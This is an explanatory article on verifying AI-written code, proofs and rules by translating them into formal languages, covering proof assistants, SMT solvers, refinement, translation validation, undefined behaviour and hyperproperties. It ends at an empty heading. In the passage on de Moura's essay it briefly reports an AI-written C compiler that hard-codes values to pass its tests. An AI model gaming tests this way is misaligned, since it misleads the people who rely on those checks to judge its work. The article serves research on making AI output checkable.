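# Where bugs hide when AI outputs are verified by translating them into another language

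## What is checked when an AI's output is translated and then verified

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a program, a circuit or a chain of reasoning meets an exactly stated requirement. Testing checks a program's outputs on some inputs, whereas a proof covers every possible input, and a computer can check the proof step by step. For decades the method took too much labor for ordinary software, because specialists had to write the proofs by hand, and the best-known verified systems each took many person-years. Language models now write a large and growing share of new code, faster than anyone can review it, which increases the need for verification. They have also become good at writing formal proofs, which reduces the labor involved.

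AI models usually write in languages that no proof checker takes as input. A Rust program, a page of mathematics or a paragraph of traffic law must first be translated into a language in which every symbol has an exact meaning, and the checker then works on the translation. Many current proposals for trusting AI-written code, proofs and rules work this way. Their shared weakness is that the checker checks the translation, while people rely on the original.

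Suppose a bank wants its payment routine never to overdraw an account. An engineer writes this as a specification, a formal statement of what the routine must do, which here is that the balance is at least zero after every call. An AI writes the routine in a language such as Rust; this is the source. A translator, which may be an ordinary program or another model, produces a version in the checker's language, the target. The checker takes the target and the specification, usually with a proof that connects them, and accepts or rejects. If it accepts, the bank compiles the source, not the target, and runs it with customers' money. To conclude that the running program does what the bank wanted, someone then has to infer that the specification captures what the bank wanted and that the running program behaves as the target does.

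### Proof assistants, solvers and what one has to trust

Two kinds of program do most of this checking. One is the proof assistant, in which people or models write proofs in a formal language and which checks that every step follows from the rules of a logic. Lean and Rocq matter most here. Their design separates finding a proof from checking it. The search can use elaborate automation, guesswork or a language model, and even many bugs in it are tolerable, because it must end by giving a complete proof to the kernel, the small part of the program that makes the final decision. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), asks in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* for a kernel of a few thousand lines, small enough for people to audit completely. Others have written independent kernels for Lean. In a June 2026 talk, the Lean project listed several, written in Rust and in Lean itself,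 alongside the reference kernel in C++, reasoning that a disagreement between two kernels exposes a bug that neither would catch alone.

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver works without a written proof. A user gives it a formula about numbers, arrays and the like, and it determines whether any values make the formula true. For example, if the formula requires a whole number greater than 3 and less than 5, the solver returns 4. If the upper limit is 4 instead, it reports that no such number exists. To prove that a claim always holds, the user has the solver look for an exception. If no exception exists, the claim is proved, and if one does, the solver can return it as a counterexample. De Moura also created Z3, one of the most widely used solvers, and the Lean talk gives his experience with it as a reason for starting Lean. Z3's proofs for whole programs were so brittle that a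 minor edit to the code could break them.

The two kinds of checker also differ in how much must be trusted. The trusted base of a verification result is everything that must be correct for the result to be reliable. With a proof assistant, the checking part of that base can be tiny. If a verifier relies on a solver's answer alone, the base includes the solver, which is a large and heavily optimised program, and the code that turns programs into solver queries. The Lean talk calls the trusted base of Dafny, a verification language built this way, "vast". Lean competes with Dafny, but the description is reasonable.

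In practice, the checker is a small part of what has to be trusted. *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions behind the machine-checked correctness proof of seL4, an operating-system kernel. The proof assumes that about 340 lines of hand-written ARM assembly and about 1,200 lines of startup code are correct, that the hardware works as the formal model predicts, and that devices do not overwrite the kernel's memory. The list ends with the prover and the consistency of logic itself, which the developers think are much less likely to cause problems than the earlier items.

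### Four uses

The most direct use is on code. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) used translators to turn each function in cryptographic Rust code from production systems into a Lean function. They then stated what the functions should compute and divided the proofs between people and two AI provers. One function calculates how far a cryptographic protocol may shrink its problem in a single round, and an AI prover called Aleph proved that the result never exceeds the permitted maximum. Lean's kernel re-checked that proof just as it would a person's. Aleph proved two of the six theorems about this function. When the paper came out, the other four were still marked "sorry", Lean's marker for a missing proof.

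Mathematicians use the same tool on their own arguments. In 2020 Peter Scholze, who had doubts about one of his own proofs, challenged others to formalize it, and a team under Johan Commelin did so in Lean with only minor corrections. AI has since made formalization much faster. According to de Moura, one mathematician working with an AI agent formalized the prime number theorem, which describes how primes thin out among large numbers, in three weeks and 25,000 lines; the previous formalization had taken dozens of people more than a year. The kernel checks that the formal proof establishes the formal statement, but mathematicians still have to read the definitions to determine whether that statement is the theorem they had in mind.

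Translations of written rules are harder to check because there is no official formal version to compare them with. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) had language models turn 150 Texas traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules into logical formulas. The model then translated each formula back into English and that English into a second formula, and Z3 checked whether the two formulas were equivalent, taking under a second per query. Equivalence is evidence that the first translation was right, but they note that it is no guarantee, because both formulas can reflect the same misreading.

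The fourth use compares new code with old. Companies and governments want to move programs from C to Rust, a language that rules out many memory errors, and models can do the rewriting. Kim, Ryu and Hong (2026), in *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof*, compile both programs to LLVM IR, an intermediate form that the usual compilers for both languages produce on the way to machine code. An AI agent then writes a proof that the C program could do everything the Rust program can do, and Rocq checks the proof. Out of 519 translations, they proved 486 correct and found three wrong, leaving 30 without a verdict. An average case took 23 minutes and $2.91. The C program serves as the specification, so nobody has to write one, but any bug in the C program that is faithfully copied into Rust will pass the check.

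### What proponents hope for

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), a position paper, proposes the most ambitious version of the idea. It defines a guaranteed safe AI system as one that has a quantitative safety guarantee based on three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't. Testing alone does not qualify, because it can miss failures.

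Their optimism depends on the fact that finding a program and its proof is much harder than checking the proof. People can therefore let a powerful and opaque system do the search, without having to understand that system, and confirm the result with a checker that may need only a few hundred lines of human-written code. Two of the paper's worked examples are close to the uses above. In one, AI translates C into Rust with provable guarantees, and in the other, verified re-implementations completely replace buggy legacy software.

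De Moura made the case again in February 2026, with better evidence. He reports that Claude, a general-purpose model, converted the compression library zlib from C to Lean with minimal human guidance, then proved that compressing and decompressing any file under a gigabyte gives back the original. He contrasts this with an AI-written C compiler that hard-codes values to pass its tests. He argues that "a proof cannot be gamed", whereas a sufficiently adversarial system can overfit to any fixed set of tests.

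That sentence is true of one link in the chain, but de Moura's own example shows how much the others matter. The zlib theorem is about the Lean program. The evidence connecting that program to the C library in everyday use is that it passed the library's existing test suite, which de Moura describes as confirming that the two behave the same. Earlier in the same essay, though, he insists that tests give confidence and only proofs give guarantees. People who run the Lean version instead of the C one don't need that connection, and his long-term plan is to have code and proofs in a single language, with no translation between them. For now, most of the software that anyone wants to verify is in some other language.

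Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a £59 million programme that, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, aims to create fleets of AI agents that model and verify critical systems. After its launch, the programme shifted towards general tools and cybersecurity because AI had advanced faster than its founders expected. An updated thesis of May 2026 sets out the new plan. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's director, Ammann, writes that as proof search scales, the trust base concentrates in the specifications and the assumptions around them, and people will need to audit those. She also raises a concern that applies directly to translation, which is that someone who did not produce a proof needs good reason to think that it concerns the system in question "and not some other system".

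### The argument in four premises

Written out, the reasoning that takes one from an accepted proof to a trustworthy system has four premises:

1. The specification matches what the person wanted.
2. The checker accepts a target only if the target meets the specification.
3. The target allows every behaviour of the source.
4. The source runs in the conditions that the verification assumed.

If all four premises hold and the checker accepts, the running system does what the person wanted. We call these premises "specification", "checker", "translation" and "conditions".

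The argument is a chain of inclusions. Let $R$ be the set of things the running system can do, $S$ what the source can do according to the rules of its language, $T$ what the target can do, $\Phi$ what the specification permits, and $W$ what the person would be content with. Then the conditions premise gives $R \subseteq S$, the translation premise gives $S \subseteq T$, the checker premise together with an acceptance gives $T \subseteq \Phi$, and the specification premise gives $\Phi \subseteq W$. So

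$$R \subseteq S \subseteq T \subseteq \Phi \subseteq W,$$

and anything the running system does is something the person would accept. This works for requirements that one can judge one run at a time, like the bank's rule about overdrafts. A break anywhere voids the conclusion, however solid the rest of the chain.

Mistakes that make the proof harder do much less harm than mistakes that make it easier. If an overcautious translator produces a target that can fail in ways the source never does, $T$ is too big, the proof gets harder or stops going through, and somebody loses time. If the translator drops a way in which the source really can fail, $T$ is too small, the proof gets easier, and the checker accepts it. The same applies to specifications. People notice when a proof fails because the specification demands too much, but they tend not to investigate a proof that succeeds because the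 specification demands too little.

The argument also shows the benefit of keeping the AI outside the trusted base. Klaus and colleagues write that AI output cannot compromise soundness in their pipeline because the kernel checks every proof. They are right as far as the checker premise goes, but the kernel gives no such protection if a model also wrote the specification or did the translating. In the Texas experiment a model did the translating, which is why Amrollahi and his coauthors had to look for another kind of check.

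The chain is shorter for mathematics and law because there is no program to run. A formal theorem or rule must mean the same as the informal one. Researchers call this requirement faithfulness, and it replaces both the specification premise and the translation premise. In the C-to-Rust case, the old program's behaviour replaces $\Phi$, and the specification premise becomes the assumption that people were happy with the old program.

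The three components of guaranteed safe AI correspond to three of the four premises. The safety specification corresponds to the specification premise, the verifier to the checker premise, and the world model to the conditions premise. The translation premise has no corresponding component. This may be natural in a paper about AI systems in general, where the verifier is supposed to deal with the system itself. But when the verifier receives only a translation of the system, someone has to supply the missing component.

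On the conditions premise, the paper calculates that if the world model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a system proved safe for $n$ steps should be safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. This bound shrinks quickly as $n$ grows. With an error rate of one in a thousand, even a flawless proof covering a thousand steps guarantees only about a 37 percent chance of safety.

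Security researchers Murray and van Oorschot had already argued in 2018, in *Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects*, that a proof about a formal model carries over to a deployed system if and only if the model matches the system's real behaviour with respect to the property in question. Their example is row-hammer, a class of hardware attack that alters memory cells without writing to them. It violates the model's implicit assumption that only a write to a cell can change it, but it doesn't refute any theorem about seL4 or other systems. Murray and van Oorschot compare lists of assumptions to the fine print of an insurance policy. The comparison is apt, since even the main theorem can be hard to understand. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week to understand seL4's well enough to lecture on it.

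The proof still has value. Murray and van Oorschot quote Gerwin Klein, one of seL4's developers, who says that it takes 7,500 lines of C "out of the equation" and leaves people to examine what remains. Four premises are far less to examine than a whole program, though somebody still has to examine them.

### A midpoint that passes its proof

Binary search, the standard way to look something up in a sorted list, computes the midpoint of two whole numbers at every step to decide where to look next. Suppose an AI writes the obvious midpoint function, which returns $(a+b)/2$ rounded down, using 32-bit integers, which range from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. The specification requires the result to lie between $a$ and $b$ whenever $0 \le a \le b$. The translator rewrites the function in a proof assistant using mathematical integers, which have no largest value.

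If $a \le b$, then $2a \le a+b \le 2b$. Halving gives $a \le (a+b)/2 \le b$, and since $a$ and $b$ are whole numbers, rounding the middle term down cannot take it below $a$. The kernel correctly accepts this one-line proof.

When the source runs with $a$ and $b$ both equal to 2,000,000,000, the sum should be 4,000,000,000, which does not fit in a signed 32-bit integer. On a machine where 32-bit addition wraps around, the result is too low by $2^{32}$, or 4,294,967,296, which gives −294,967,296. Half of that is −147,483,648, so a binary search that used it as the midpoint would look for an element before the start of the list.

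The translation premise failed. For this input the source returns −147,483,648 and the target can return only 2,000,000,000, so the source has a behaviour that the target does not allow. The other premises hold. The specification is fine, because a midpoint should lie between the two numbers. The checker made no mistake, because the theorem is true of unbounded integers. The machine also ran the source correctly, because the source language uses wrapping arithmetic.

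If the translator had attached a note that its output is valid only while $a+b$ is at most 2,147,483,647, the theorem would have included that limit as a condition, and anyone who called the function with larger numbers would have broken the conditions premise instead. The bug and the wrong answer would be the same, but the note would have given people a chance to foresee the problem and changed who has to fix it.

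Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, recalls his shock on learning that this bug was in a binary search that Jon Bentley had proved correct and then tested in the textbook *Programming Pearls*. The midpoint calculation can overflow when the list is very long. According to Academia Sinica's *A Survey of Binary Search*, people have argued ever since over whether the fault lies in the algorithm or in the integer type, which amounts to a disagreement about which premise to blame. Blame is harder to assign because, with 32-bit integers, the overflow requires a list of over a billion entries, and no ordinary computer could hold one when Bentley's book appeared in 1986. His program depended on an unstated limit on list length, which held for years until computers had enough memory to exceed it.

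The usual repair is to compute $a + (b-a)/2$, in which no intermediate value exceeds $b$. An SMT solver can also find the fault, as shown in Hackage's *Documentation.SBV.Examples.BitPrecise.BrokenSearch*, an example from the documentation for a Haskell library that queries such solvers. The example states the original midpoint over 32-bit integers, and the solver reports an overflow with a pair of values that cause it. The repaired versions pass, and the example also shows that they agree with a midpoint computed in 64 bits, where the sum fits. The same solver would have found no overflow if the example had used unbounded integers.

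Aeneas, one of the translators that Klaus and colleagues used, makes this mistake difficult. It turns every Rust addition into an operation that returns either a sum or an explicit failure. A proof that the midpoint function always returns a value would therefore be impossible to complete until an engineer added the bound on $a+b$ as a precondition. Klaus and colleagues use such bounds in their own proofs. For one function that does arithmetic modulo a prime $p$, they require $p^2$ to fit in 64 bits and every input to be less than $p$, and then show that none of its thirteen arithmetic operations can overflow. The theorem states these bounds for the people who call the function, who are responsible for meeting them.

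## What it means for a translation to preserve behaviour

The chain of inclusions above treats a program as the set of its possible behaviours. To check whether a particular translation fits the chain, we need to know what counts as a behaviour and whether the source or the target should have the larger set.

A program's behaviour is usually defined in terms of its runs. A run, or trace, is a record of what an outside observer could see during one execution. In CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness, a run consists mainly of the program's inputs and outputs, plus whether it terminates and whether it ends normally or with an error. The notation $[\![P]\!]$ denotes the set of all runs that a program $P$ can produce under the semantics of its language, the exact rules for what programs in that language do. A program can have many runs because it can receive different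 inputs, and sometimes because the language leaves a choice open, such as which of two threads goes first.

A property is also a set of runs, the ones that the specification permits. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, give the example of a rule that a system may not write to the network after reading a file, which is the set of all runs in which no network write follows a file read. A program $P$ satisfies a property $\varphi$ when all of its runs are in $\varphi$, written $[\![P]\!] \subseteq \varphi$. Suppose $\varphi$ contains only the runs $t_1$, $t_2$ and $t_3$, as in an example from *Journey Beyond Full Abstraction* (2018). A program whose only run is $t_1$ satisfies $\varphi$, but a program with the runs $t_1$ and $t_4$ does not, however rarely $t_4$ happens.

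### The inclusion rule

Let $P$ be the program that runs and $M$ the program that somebody proved something about. Then

$$[\![P]\!] \subseteq [\![M]\!] \ \text{ and } \ [\![M]\!] \subseteq \varphi \quad\text{imply}\quad [\![P]\!] \subseteq \varphi.$$

Every run of $P$ is a run of $M$ by the first inclusion, and is therefore in $\varphi$ by the second. When the first inclusion holds, $P$ refines $M$.

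The inclusion $[\![P]\!] \subseteq [\![M]\!]$ is the weakest condition that guarantees that the program $P$ inherits every property of the model $M$. The set $[\![M]\!]$ is itself a property, and $M$ satisfies it trivially. If $P$ inherits every property of $M$, it must satisfy this one too, which means $[\![P]\!] \subseteq [\![M]\!]$. Abate, Blanco and colleagues (2019) state this equivalence for compilers in *Trace-Relating Compiler Correctness and Secure Compilation*. So if a translator misses a single run of the real program, at least one theorem about the model is false of the program, though that theorem may be unimportant.

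The definition of a run has to include executions that never finish. Otherwise a program that loops forever on every input would have no runs, and since the empty set is a subset of every set, it would refine every program. CompCert avoids this by recording whether the program terminates. Clarkson and Schneider make every run infinite, repeating the last state forever if the program stops.

The midpoint function fails the rule at the first inclusion, because the version over unbounded integers lacks the runs in which the sum overflows.

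### What the reverse inclusion is good for

Now suppose that $[\![M]\!] \subseteq [\![P]\!]$ and the model leaves out some of what the program can do. A proof about $M$ then does not cover the runs that $M$ leaves out. If $P$ can print 1, 2 or 3 and $M$ can print only 1 or 2, we can prove that $M$ never prints 3, even though $P$ can.

Such a model is still useful for finding bugs. If $M$ has a run outside $\varphi$, that run also belongs to $P$, so the bug is real. If a model instead satisfies the inclusion rule, a bad run of $M$ may be one that $P$ could never produce, which makes it a false alarm that someone has to investigate. According to *U-Turn* (2025), industry often prefers bug-finding methods because they raise no false alarms. Its examples are ordinary testing and bounded model checking, which explores executions only up to a fixed limit.

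The keynote *Underapproximate Reasoning at Scale*, on bug-finding tools, describes the trade-off in terms of paths through a program. A proof has to cover every path but can leave out details along the way, while a bug finder can skip paths but has to keep the details of those it follows. When users of Pulse, an analyser for C++, limited it to tracking 20 alternatives instead of 50, it still found 97 percent of the issues and ran 2.75 times as fast. That works well for a bug finder but would invalidate a proof, because the skipped paths could contain anything.

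### Compilers and model extractors

A compiler turns a program that someone may have verified into one that runs, so the target must refine the source. CompCert's main theorem establishes this for the central part of the compiler. The CompCert manual derives the inclusion rule as a corollary: if every behaviour of the source is acceptable, so is the behaviour of the compiled code.

A compiler can remove some of a program's possible runs, because the target only has to refine the source. *A Validated Semantics for LLVM IR* (Lee, 2021) gives the example of a program with two threads, one that prints 1 and one that prints 2. The language allows either order, so a compiler may produce machine code that always prints 1 first.

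Aeneas and similar tools work in the opposite direction. They start from code that runs and produce a model for use in proofs, so the target must have every run that the source has. Translating the two-thread program into one that always prints 1 first was correct as compilation, but it would be a serious error here. Someone could prove from the model that 1 always comes first, while users of the real program would sometimes see 2 first.

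Saying that a translator "preserves semantics" can therefore mean inclusion in either direction. The program that runs must have the smaller set of behaviours, whether it is the source or the target of the translation, so a tool that checks whether a compiler's target refines its source gives the wrong guarantee for a model extractor unless the user swaps the two programs.

The seL4 team used the rule to save work. *seL4*, by Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, describes a 4,970-line abstract specification of the kernel in the proof assistant Isabelle and an 8,830-line implementation in C. The proof that the C code refines the specification took around 25 person-years. The team could then prove security properties of the specification, which is much simpler to reason about, and carry them down to the C code. They estimate that this reduced the effort of their information-flow proof by about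 a factor of ten.

### Equivalence, and agreement on tests

Two programs are equivalent if $[\![P]\!] = [\![M]\!]$, so that each refines the other. Some researchers expect this of compilers. According to Kasampalis (2021), in *Translation Validation for Compilation Verification*, compilation should neither alter existing behaviours nor add new ones. Taken literally, that is too strict for C, which often doesn't specify the order in which a program evaluates the parts of an expression, so the compiler has to pick one. But equivalence is useful when it is achievable, because theorems and bugs carry over in both directions.

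For deterministic programs, refinement and equivalence are the same. Suppose $P$ and $M$ each have exactly one run for every input. If $P$'s run on every input is also a run of $M$, it must be $M$'s only run on that input, so the two programs do the same thing. Many functions that just compute a result from their arguments are deterministic, which is probably why people often use "refines" and "is equivalent to" interchangeably.

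Agreement on tests is much weaker than either relation. It shows that two programs behave the same in some runs, but they could still differ on untested inputs. A function of two 32-bit integers has $2^{64}$ possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests per second would take almost 600 years. If the program isn't deterministic, even a tested input can produce a different result later. The two-thread program might print 1 first ten thousand times in the laboratory and 2 first on a busier machine.

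Lee makes the same point about compilers. Tools that generate random programs have found hundreds of bugs in commercial compilers, but there are infinitely many programs to compile, so testing alone cannot guarantee that a compiler is correct.

### Undefined behaviour

In C, $[\![P]\!]$ can be hard to determine. Some operations, such as reading outside an array or overflowing a signed integer, have undefined behaviour, which means that the language imposes no requirement on what the program does. Programmers are responsible for avoiding these operations. If a program performs one on some input, every possible run with that input belongs to $[\![P]\!]$, and a compiler may substitute any behaviour for that input.

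Lee's definition of refinement allows for this. It requires that, for each input, either the source can have undefined behaviour, or the target has none and can do only what the source can do.

Whether a rewrite is correct may depend entirely on the semantics. For example, replacing the test $a+b>a$ with $b>0$ is correct in ordinary arithmetic, where the two always agree. In Lee's counterexample for computer arithmetic, $a$ is the largest 32-bit integer, 2,147,483,647, and $b$ is 1. If addition wraps around, the sum is −2,147,483,648, so the first test is false while the second is true, and the rewrite is wrong. If overflow is undefined, as in C, the source program permits any answer here, so the rewrite is correct.

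LLVM, the compiler framework that Lee studied, has a placeholder called undef that stands for an arbitrary integer. Having an overflowing addition return undef wouldn't justify the rewrite. When $a$ is the largest 32-bit integer, no other 32-bit integer is greater, so $a+b>a$ would still be false. LLVM therefore has a stronger marker called poison, which spreads to the results of most operations that use it. With poison, the whole comparison has no reliable value, so the compiler can replace it with "true".

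Compiler writers go to this trouble for speed. In one of Lee's examples, removing one instruction from a loop makes the loop up to 39 percent faster, depending on the processor. The change is valid only if a certain overflow is undefined.

This speed makes verification harder. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) note in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* that the proof covers a compiled program only if the source executes without undefined behaviour. Abate and colleagues explain that since 2010 CompCert has had an additional theorem, which covers the part of a run before the undefined operation. Anything may happen after that operation. To show that a compiled program never writes to the disk, one therefore has to show that the source never writes to the disk and never performs an undefined operation.

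Undefined behaviour can make a proof about the source fail for the compiled program, even when the verifier and the compiler both work correctly. Suppose a verifier translates C code into a model with wrapping arithmetic, and someone proves that $a+b>a$ is false for the two numbers above. The compiler follows the C rules and produces a program in which the test is true. The proof covers $[\![P]\!]$ under the wrapping semantics, but the compiler's guarantee uses the C semantics, under which $[\![P]\!]$ is a larger set. Ruling out this mismatch requires either checking that the two tools use the same semantics or proving that the source never overflows.

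### Events that only one language has

Inclusion also assumes that the two programs have comparable runs, which isn't always true. CakeML, a verified compiler for a dialect of the language ML, produces machine code that can run out of memory, while the semantics of its source language has no such event. If the machine code runs out of memory, it has a run that the source lacks.

Abate and colleagues deal with this by relaxing the requirement that the runs be identical. For every run $t$ of the compiled program, the source must have a run $s$ related to $t$ in a way the compiler's developers specify. For CakeML, $t$ either equals $s$ or follows $s$ up to some point and then stops for lack of memory. As a result, nobody can prove from the source alone that the compiled program won't run out of memory.

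People have to read and judge the definition of the relation too. If it relates every source run to every target run, every compiler counts as correct. Abate and colleagues also give a less obvious example, which relates $s$ to $t$ whenever some program can produce $s$ before compilation and $t$ after it. Every compiler is correct under this relation too, even though it sounds like a reasonable description of compiling, because the program being compiled always meets this condition.

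### Secrets and other properties of whole sets

A program that holds a secret number and may print any number meets the policy that possible outputs must not depend on secrets, because the set of numbers it might print is the same whatever the secret is. A second program that always prints the secret refines the first, because the first could also have printed any number the second prints. But the second program violates the policy, because the secret completely determines its output. Clarkson and Schneider use a smaller version, in which a system outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit.

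The inclusion rule is still valid, but it doesn't apply here because this policy is not a set of permitted runs. A run that prints 7 when the secret is 7 is fine if the program could also have printed something else, so we have to look at the whole set $[\![P]\!]$ to decide whether the program satisfies the policy. Clarkson and Schneider call such a requirement a hyperproperty. Formally, it is a set $H$ of sets of runs, and a program satisfies it when $[\![P]\!] \in H$. Refinement removes runs, and the smaller set may no longer be in $H$.

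Hyperproperties aren't limited to secrecy. Clarkson and Schneider also give the example of a requirement that the mean response time over all executions stay below one second. A refinement could violate this by removing all the fast runs and keeping the slow ones.

The hyperproperties that refinement preserves are those closed under subsets, meaning that if a set of runs is acceptable, so is every subset of it. One is observational determinism, which requires that if two runs look the same to an ordinary user at the start, they continue to look the same to that user. A violation requires a pair of runs, and deleting runs never creates a new pair. Generalized noninterference, another secrecy condition, is not closed under subsets. For any two runs, it requires a third that combines the secret inputs of one with the public events of the other, and a refinement could delete that third run.

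When a tool translating code into a model cannot analyse a library call, a standard cautious choice is to let the call return any value. This only adds runs, so it is safe for ordinary properties. But if the library actually returns a secret and the program prints it, the model looks just like a program that may print any number, and a proof of secrecy could succeed for code that leaks.

Murray and colleagues avoided this problem for seL4 by choosing a definition of information-flow security that refinement preserves. Any such definition must reject the program that may print any number, since one of its refinements leaks. People writing specifications therefore have to settle choices they could otherwise leave open, at least where outsiders can see the result. In seL4, the team added a scheduler that switches between partitions of the system in a fixed order, so that the order reveals nothing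 about what the partitions are doing.

Ordinary verification tools can check some hyperproperties by self-composition, which runs two copies of the program side by side with the same public inputs and different secrets. The tool then has to prove that their public outputs always match, which is an ordinary property of the combined program. Lamport and Schneider (2021), in *Verifying Hyperproperties with TLA*, extend the technique to a larger class that includes the security conditions they had seen expressed as hyperproperties. Kestrel Institute's *Hyperproperties Project* changes the notion of refinement instead. Its specifications are sets of acceptable programs, and each refinement step narrows the set, so a requirement on programs still holds after every later step, even if it concerns secrecy or memory use.

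### Running time

A proof that a translation preserves behaviour doesn't cover anything the model of a program's runs leaves out, and most models leave out time. CompCert's manual excludes execution time and memory consumption from observable behaviour. A compiler could therefore turn a password check that always takes the same time into one whose duration depends on the password, and its correctness theorem would still hold.

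Abate and colleagues work out how much secrecy remains in this situation. They attach a duration to each run of the compiled program. If two runs look the same to the public but take 42 and 43 units of time, an attacker can tell them apart only with a clock. Correct compilation therefore guarantees secrecy only against attackers who cannot measure time.

The same limit applies to the information-flow proof for seL4. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that a partition could overrun its time slice while the kernel finishes a system call, which creates a timing channel. They left a general solution for later because the right balance between speed and leakage depends on how people use the system. The seL4 researchers needed a separate analysis of the compiled binary to bound how long the kernel can take. Klein, Andronick and colleagues list this analysis alongside the correctness proofs.

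## Checking one translation at a time

Refinement defines a correct translation, and there are two ways to establish it for real programs. One is to prove once that the translator handles every program correctly, as Xavier Leroy did for CompCert. The other, called translation validation, is to leave the translator unproved and compare each target with its source after the translator has run. Kim and colleagues, who apply translation validation to AI-written Rust, credit the idea to a 1998 paper by Amir Pnueli, Michael Siegel and Eli Singerman. In 2000 George Necula published a validator for an optimizing compiler.

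The two methods establish statements of different strength. A correctness proof for a compiler $C$ shows that

$$[\![C(S)]\!] \subseteq [\![S]\!] \quad \text{for every source program } S,$$

whereas a validator shows $[\![T]\!] \subseteq [\![S]\!]$ for one source $S$ and one target $T$. The weaker statement is enough for anyone who only wants to run $T$, and it is much easier to get for existing compilers. LLVM has about 2.6 million lines of C++, and Lopes and Regehr, in *Translation Validation of Bounded Exhaustive Test Cases*, explain that it is too hard to recover the high-level algorithms from such code in order to prove anything about them. CompCert avoided this because Leroy designed it for verification. *Finding Wrong-Code Bugs in the Wild*, an older post on Regehr's blog, praises CompCert but doubts that its developers could keep up with the new optimizations, language features and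 processors that people expect a compiler to support. When a validator meets something unfamiliar, it just fails to validate that one function.

If the translator is a language model, the first method isn't available because, as Kim and colleagues point out, a model doesn't follow an algorithm that anyone could verify. People can only check what it produces.

### Proving the validator correct

A validator is itself a program and can have bugs, so it joins the trusted base. Jean-Baptiste Tristan and Leroy removed it again by proving validators correct, in 2008 for a compiler pass that reorders instructions and in 2009 for one that moves calculations to places where the program performs them less often. For a validator $V$, such a theorem says that

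$$V(S,T) = \text{accept} \ \text{ implies } \ [\![T]\!] \subseteq [\![S]\!], \quad \text{for all } S \text{ and } T.$$

The translator doesn't appear in this statement, so its developers can rewrite it or replace it with a language model without changing the proof. If they discard every target that $V$ rejects, the remaining targets are as trustworthy as those of a translator proved correct. The theorem doesn't guarantee that $V$ is useful, though, since a validator that rejects everything satisfies it. Developers can find out how many correct translations a validator accepts only by using it.

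Few validators have such a proof. Lopes, Lee and colleagues (2021) note in *Alive2* that the verified ones tend to handle a single kind of transformation, because general tools are more complicated and so harder to verify. Their own tool, described below, is general and unverified.

### Matching two programs

A validator can't compare two programs run by run, because a loop may repeat any number of times. It can instead cut both programs into short stretches without loops and compare those. Kim and colleagues illustrate this with a C function that reports whether a list of $n$ numbers contains a duplicate. It sorts a copy of the list, then steps through it with an index $i$, comparing each element with the one before. The Rust translation also sorts a copy, but it slides a window two elements wide along the list and has no index. The comparison takes four steps:

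1. Match points in the two programs. Here the start of the C function corresponds to the start of the Rust function, and likewise for the starts of the two loops and for the two exits.
2. State a relation between the variables at each matched pair. At the start of the loops, the two sorted copies are the same list, the Rust window begins at position $i-1$, and $i$ is at least 1 and less than $n$.
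3. Generate conditions. For each stretch between matched points, the validator assumes the relation at the beginning, executes both programs with symbols in place of numbers, and requires the relation at the end. In this example, one pass through the loops must either end both with the same answer or bring both back to the start with $i$ increased by one.
4. Ask a solver for values that satisfy the relation at the beginning of a stretch and violate it at the end.

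If no such values exist for any stretch, the programs agree on lists of every length, because the relation holds when the loops start and each pass preserves it.

Finding the relation is usually the hard part, but whoever proposes it doesn't have to be trusted. The relations at the two ends are fixed in advance, because the programs must receive the same input and return the same output. A bad guess about the relations in between makes some condition fail, so the validator rejects a translation that may have been correct, but a bad guess can't make it accept a wrong one. Some compilers therefore supply hints to their validators, and Kim and colleagues leave the search to their AI agent.

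### Doubling and halving an 8-bit number

Suppose the source computes $x \times 2 / 2$ and an optimizer replaces this with $x$, where $x$ is an unsigned 8-bit number, from 0 to 255. There are no loops, so the only points to match are the start, where both programs have the same $x$, and the end, where they should return the same result. If arithmetic wraps around at 256, the solver has to find an $x$ for which

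$$\frac{2x \bmod 256}{2} \neq x.$$

One answer is $x = 128$. Doubling gives 256, which wraps to 0, and half of 0 is 0, so the source returns 0 but the target returns 128. The rewrite is wrong for half of all inputs, since the source returns $x - 128$ for every $x$ from 128 up.

LLVM also lets a compiler attach a flag to an arithmetic instruction to say that it never overflows. If it does overflow, the result is poison, so the compiler may substitute any value. With the flag on the multiplication, the source requires a particular answer only when $2x$ fits in 8 bits, so the solver looks for an $x$ with

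$$2x \le 255 \quad \text{and} \quad 2x/2 \neq x.$$

No such input exists, so the validator accepts the rewrite. For $x = 128$ the target still returns 128, which is now a value the source allows. The reverse rewrite, from $x$ to the flagged $x \times 2 / 2$, would be wrong, because the target would return poison where the source returned 128.

The query is more complicated if the programs can make arbitrary choices. Let $N_S$ and $N_T$ stand for the choices made in the source and the target. For every input $I$ and output $O$, refinement requires that

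$$\big(\exists N_T.\ T(I, N_T) = O\big) \ \Rightarrow\ \big(\exists N_S.\ S(I, N_S) = O\big).$$

If some choice lets the target produce an output, some choice must let the source produce it too. To refute this, a solver has to find an output of the target and show that no choice in the source leads to it, which is much harder than finding a single number.

Such choices arise even in simple code. LLVM's placeholder undef can take a different value each time a program uses it, so replacing $x \times 2$ with $x + x$ is wrong. If $x$ is undef, the source always produces an even number, but the target could produce $3 + 4 = 7$.

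JavaScript has no undefined behaviour, which makes validation simpler. *Translation Validation for JIT Compiler in the V8 JavaScript Engine* (Kwon, Kwon and colleagues, 2024) works through a real bug in the compiler that Chrome uses. A function should have returned $-0$ when its argument was false. The optimizer replaced floating-point addition with faster integer addition, and integers have only one zero, so the optimized function returned 0. The solver searches for an input on which the two versions differ and finds "false". The conversion to integers was missing a check for negative zero.

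### Alive2 and the LLVM optimizer

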